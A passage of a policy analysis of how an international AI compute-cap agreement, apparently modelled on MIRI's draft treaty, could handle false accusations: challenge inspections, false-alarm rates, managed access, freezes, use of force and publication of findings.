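A compute agreement could also let someone other than a government start an inquiry. The chemical convention does not let OPCW staff do so, as the director general reminded member states in a statement (OPCW, 2025). States have been reluctant to use their own right to request a challenge inspection, and the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) shows the inspectorate still preparing for one, though no state has ever requested it. MIRI's draft improves on this by letting the Council act on its technical staff's analysis without an accuser, although decisions would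 still require consensus. A fixed number of surprise visits each year would go further, because inspectors would stay in practice and states would no longer take a visit as an insult.

The choice of inspectors can also favour one side. The chemical convention bars nationals of both the accuser and the accused from the team. Under MIRI's draft both governments must approve the inspectors, so Country B could reject every name. The draft also requires lists agreed in advance, which would help as long as the head of the technical body can choose from them when the two sides disagree.

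### How far to trust the result

In the earlier example, an accusation that took no effort or risk to make raised the estimated probability of cheating to 9.5%. Suppose inspectors now visit the named site and would catch a violation 90% of the time. Suppose they would also wrongly report one at 5% of innocent sites (the false alarm rate), perhaps because they misread a power record or a rerun of logged work doesn't match the log. Nobody has measured either rate for AI chips, so the results illustrate how these numbers combine and are not a forecast.

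Out of 1,000 such charges, 95 would be true and 905 false. Inspectors would report violations in about 86 of the true cases and 45 of the false ones. Nine or ten of the 869 sites found clean would be hiding a violation, so a clean inspection lowers the probability of a violation from 9.5% to about 1.1%. Reports of violations are less reliable, because about a third would be wrong.

Repeated charges raise the risk of a false finding. If Country A makes ten baseless charges in a year and each inspection has the same 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year on one party's territory, and 20 baseless charges would bring the chance to 64%. Country A would need only one false finding to claim that it had been right from the start.

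The remedy is to announce a violation only when two independent checks both find one. Inspectors might count the chips in the building while a second team, which hasn't seen their notes, works from electricity records and staff interviews. The chance that both wrongly report a violation is 0.25%, so ten baseless charges would have about a 2.5% chance of producing a false finding. But requiring both checks lowers the chance of detecting a real violation from 90% to 81%.

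| Result of two checks | If the state is guilty | If it is innocent | Probability of a violation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report a violation | 81% | 0.25% | 97% |
| They disagree | 18% | 9.5% | 17% |
| Neither reports one | 1% | 90.25% | 0.1% |

The middle row is the reason for having three standard findings: a violation, no violation at this site, and "unable to determine". When the checks disagree, inspectors could not honestly report either of the first two, because a 17% probability of a violation is higher than before the inspection but still leaves the state probably innocent. An "unable to determine" finding would help a dishonest accuser, though. Over ten baseless charges, the chance that the checks disagree at least once is about 63%, and Country A could then say for years that inspectors had failed to clear its rival.

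A third check, used only when the first two disagree, removes most of that problem and restores detection. If two of the three checks decide the result, inspectors would catch 97% of violations, and the chance of at least one false finding from ten baseless charges would be about 7%. This is better than a single check on both measures, but it takes more time and staff.

All these figures assume that the checks make mistakes independently, which isn't true of two teams that rely on the same faulty meter. If half of the first team's false alarms came from a source that would also mislead the second, ten baseless charges would lead to a false finding about 23% of the time instead of 2.5%. The six layers that Baker and colleagues describe are useful here because they are largely independent.

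A finding of "unable to determine" also needs a stated reason, because of conflicting measurements, missing records and a refusal of access, only the last is strong evidence about the state's honesty. Reports under the chemical convention must assess how much access and cooperation the inspectors had. Under the test ban treaty, the accused state gets 48 hours to comment on the draft report, its comments go into an annex, and inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may attach their own observations. MIRI's draft lets the Council find that a party broke the agreement but has no finding that clears one.

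### Fishing for secrets

Country A may be less interested in the cap than in how Country B trains its models. Suppose it files a false complaint about one of Country B's real data centres instead of a cold store. If the complaint opens the site to people who report to Country A, it gives Country A an easy way to spy.

Chemical weapons inspectors work under "managed access", which lets the host protect things unrelated to the charge. The host may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and let inspectors pick a random selection of buildings instead of entering all of them. If it does, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding anything forbidden. Most of these measures would work in a data centre, but logging off the computers would not, because the evidence of a training run is inside them.

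Baker and colleagues suggest automated tests that give inspectors only a yes or no answer about compliance. If the result is unclear, the two sides can agree to release more information, but even a few kilobytes could reveal part of an algorithm. Yes-or-no answers are safe only if the accuser can't choose the questions freely. Twenty well-chosen questions can single out one possibility among about a million, so Country A could learn a great deal by asking whether a run used particular methods. A closed list of questions about quantities and dates, with none about methods, prevents this.

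It also matters who sees the results. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, unfiltered. An earlier version of the text, *Article IV* from If Anyone Builds It, kept information about declared runs private unless the agency decided that a run violated the treaty. The earlier rule protects much better against fishing. The argument for the later rule is that neither government would stake its security on an agency's summary, and that if only the agency held the evidence, it could make mistakes or be bribed without anyone noticing.

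How much secrecy matters depends on the rest of the agreement. MIRI's draft also bans research that would make AI training much more efficient, so a better method would have less commercial value, and using it might itself be a breach. If an agreement only capped compute, developers would compete mainly by getting more out of the same number of operations. Their methods would be worth more than before the cap and would need stronger protection.

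### When the run is faster than the procedure

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, 20,000 chips need about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. With 100,000 chips the same run takes 29 days.

A careful procedure might take 40 days: five for the private answer, four for a vote, one for access, two weeks for each of two checks, and two days for comments. If the 20,000 chips exist and have been running for 60 days, the finding comes on day 100 of the run, 45 days before it would end. With 100,000 chips, the run would have ended a month before Country A complained.

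Stricter caps leave even less time. Under a cap of 10^25 operations, the 20,000 chips would need about two weeks. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24, they would need about 35 hours, slightly less than the 36 hours Country B has just to acknowledge the complaint. MIRI's draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision on an inspection either. At these limits, a complaint can only lead to an inquiry after the run has finished, when the operator may already have erased the evidence.

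#### Freezing the accused

An automatic freeze would solve the timing problem. As soon as Country A filed its complaint, Country B would have to stop using the suspected chips until inspectors reported. The freeze is attractive because a finished model is easy to copy and hard to recall, and because a guilty state would no longer gain by answering slowly.

But a country could also use an automatic freeze to halt a rival with a false charge. Ten complaints a year, each triggering a 40-day freeze, could keep a data centre idle all year. At $2 an hour per chip, freezing 20,000 chips for 40 days would waste about $38 million, and Country A would pay none of it. If the starting probability of a violation were 9.5%, roughly nine freezes in ten would fall on an innocent state.

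How much a freeze harms Country B depends heavily on what Country A names. An automatic halt to any AI chips found in an undeclared building is fairly safe, because it does no harm if the building contains only meat. At a declared data centre, milder measures can achieve most of what a full stop would. Inspectors could seal the logs, stop chips from leaving, and slow the links between groups of chips, so that the site could do little except serve customers. A full stop should require a vote or a first result from inspectors, and it should expire automatically. Under MIRI's draft, emergency changes to its limits already lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them.

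The draft has no rule for pausing a run because of a complaint. Its technical body can pause a declared run that shows worrying abilities, but any Council member can veto the body's decisions. Baker and colleagues would reserve a pause of some or all of a country's AI chips for extreme emergencies because of its economic cost. They would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more intensively, and only then use more intrusive methods.

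Hardware shutoff switches could make false charges more dangerous. MIRI's commentary mentions one option for governments worried about withdrawal: switches inside chip clusters that would let the United States or China permanently shut off the other's clusters. A government that believed its own false alarm, or pretended to, could then do lasting damage before anyone had checked the claim. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action of this kind.

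#### Releasing the accuser from its duties

Country A might instead ask for permission to exceed the cap while its complaint is pending. It would have a serious argument, because if Country B is cheating, every week of restraint puts Country A further behind. The law of treaties also allows a state to suspend an agreement in response to a material breach by the other side.

That right depends on a breach, though, and a pending charge doesn't establish one. If an accusation were enough, a government with 100,000 chips could file a baseless complaint, start a forbidden run the same day, and finish it in 29 days, eleven days before inspectors cleared its rival. So the duties should stay in force until there is a finding. An honest accuser bears a risk in the meantime, which is a good reason to keep the procedure short. MIRI's draft has no provision for suspension. A party that loses confidence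 can withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters or disable them.

#### Acting on "credible evidence"

The most dangerous response to a false charge is force. Article XII of MIRI's draft lets a party take "Protective Actions", including cyber attacks and military strikes on AI hardware, on credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Article II presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits has that aim. Together, these articles mean that a convincing lie that a cold store holds 20,000 chips could give a party legal grounds to bomb it.

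Under the draft, force is a last resort after measures such as sanctions, except in emergencies. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop when the threat ends, and the Council reviews every action afterwards. But the attacking state decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, and it can block an adverse review if it sits on the Council. The draft's commentary argues that states would act in self-defence whatever a treaty said, and that clear rules make misuse less likely. The short deadlines are meant to persuade states to wait for a ruling. The commentary also cites the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent, although Iraq had by then destroyed the chemical stocks that outsiders suspected it of keeping. Under a better rule, no one could call the evidence credible until an inspection had taken place or been refused.

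### Publication and penalties

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the final inspection report goes promptly to every member state, together with the assessments of the accuser and the accused. MIRI's draft has inspectors report to the Council and has no rule on publishing their findings. It requires a state that uses force to explain itself in public, but doesn't require this of a state that makes a false charge.

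If Country A makes its charge on television, a clearance that only a few officials can read does little for Country B. The agreement could require the technical body to publish a one-page finding whenever a charge becomes public. The finding would state the site, the questions asked, the answers, and the access inspectors had, but keep technical details confidential. Governments may object that even one page could help someone identify a source. That would justify omitting how Country A learned of the site, but not withholding the answers.

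MIRI's draft also has no penalty for an unfounded complaint, though it does allow measures against a party that misuses Protective Actions. Since a penalty can deter honest accusers too, it should require proof of fabrication, such as a forged log or an altered photograph, and not merely proof that the accusation was wrong. Suspending the accuser's right to request inspections, as the test ban treaty allows, would be a better penalty than a fine. Under MIRI's consensus rule, however, a Council member would have to vote for its own punishment.

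### If a great power rejects the finding

If inspectors clear Country B, Country A may call them biased and repeat the charge. Nobody can make a great power stop, so a sceptic may conclude that the procedure binds only weak states. Russia's conduct supports this view. It made new nuclear accusations after the IAEA's 2022 visits cleared the Ukrainian sites it had named.

Other governments can still use the finding even if the accuser ignores it. MIRI points out that most AI chips depend on a few firms, including TSMC in Taiwan and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of certain essential machines. If Country A wants to cut Country B off from chips, it needs the help of the governments that control those firms. An inspectors' report that the building contains meat gives them a good reason to refuse. The report could also influence the people in Country A who vote on sanctions or on leaving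 the agreement.

The protection is weaker when the inspectors find a real violation by a great power. The great power can dismiss the finding, and countries that depend on it may decline to act. An agreement can't remove that inequality, but it can make the great power reject a published finding openly. Under a consensus rule, the great power could block the finding altogether.

### Which protections need the accuser's help

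After Country A signs the agreement, some of these protections still depend on how it behaves, and others work whatever it does.

| Protection | Does it need Country A's cooperation? |
|---|---|
| A private question first | Yes, because Country A can go straight to the press |
| A specific complaint | Yes, although inspectors can reject a vague one |
| Sharing the evidence behind the charge | Yes |
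| Two independent checks and standard findings | No, once an inspection begins |
| Limits on questions, freezes and the use of results | No, if Country A can't veto or override them |
| Publication of the finding | No, if the rule is automatic |
| Records that Country B kept before the charge | No |
| An inspection at Country B's own request | No, unless Country A has a veto |

Against an accuser who wants only headlines and never files a complaint, the most important safeguards are records and inspections on request. For a declared data centre, the records would be compute accounting that verifiers had checked all along. The cold store has no chips to account for, but inspectors who have tracked Country B's chips since they left the factory can say whether 20,000 are missing. Their answer is less reliable for chips that companies bought before tracking began.

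Country B also needs a way to bring in inspectors when Country A doesn't ask for them. Under the chemical convention, a state can request a challenge inspection only on another state's territory. But Article IX also lets a state ask the Executive Council to clarify a concern about its own compliance, and the Council must respond with appropriate help. MIRI's draft copied other parts of that article but left this one out. A compute agreement could include a stronger version, letting an accused state demand an inspection of any site that another party has publicly named, without any council member being able to block it.
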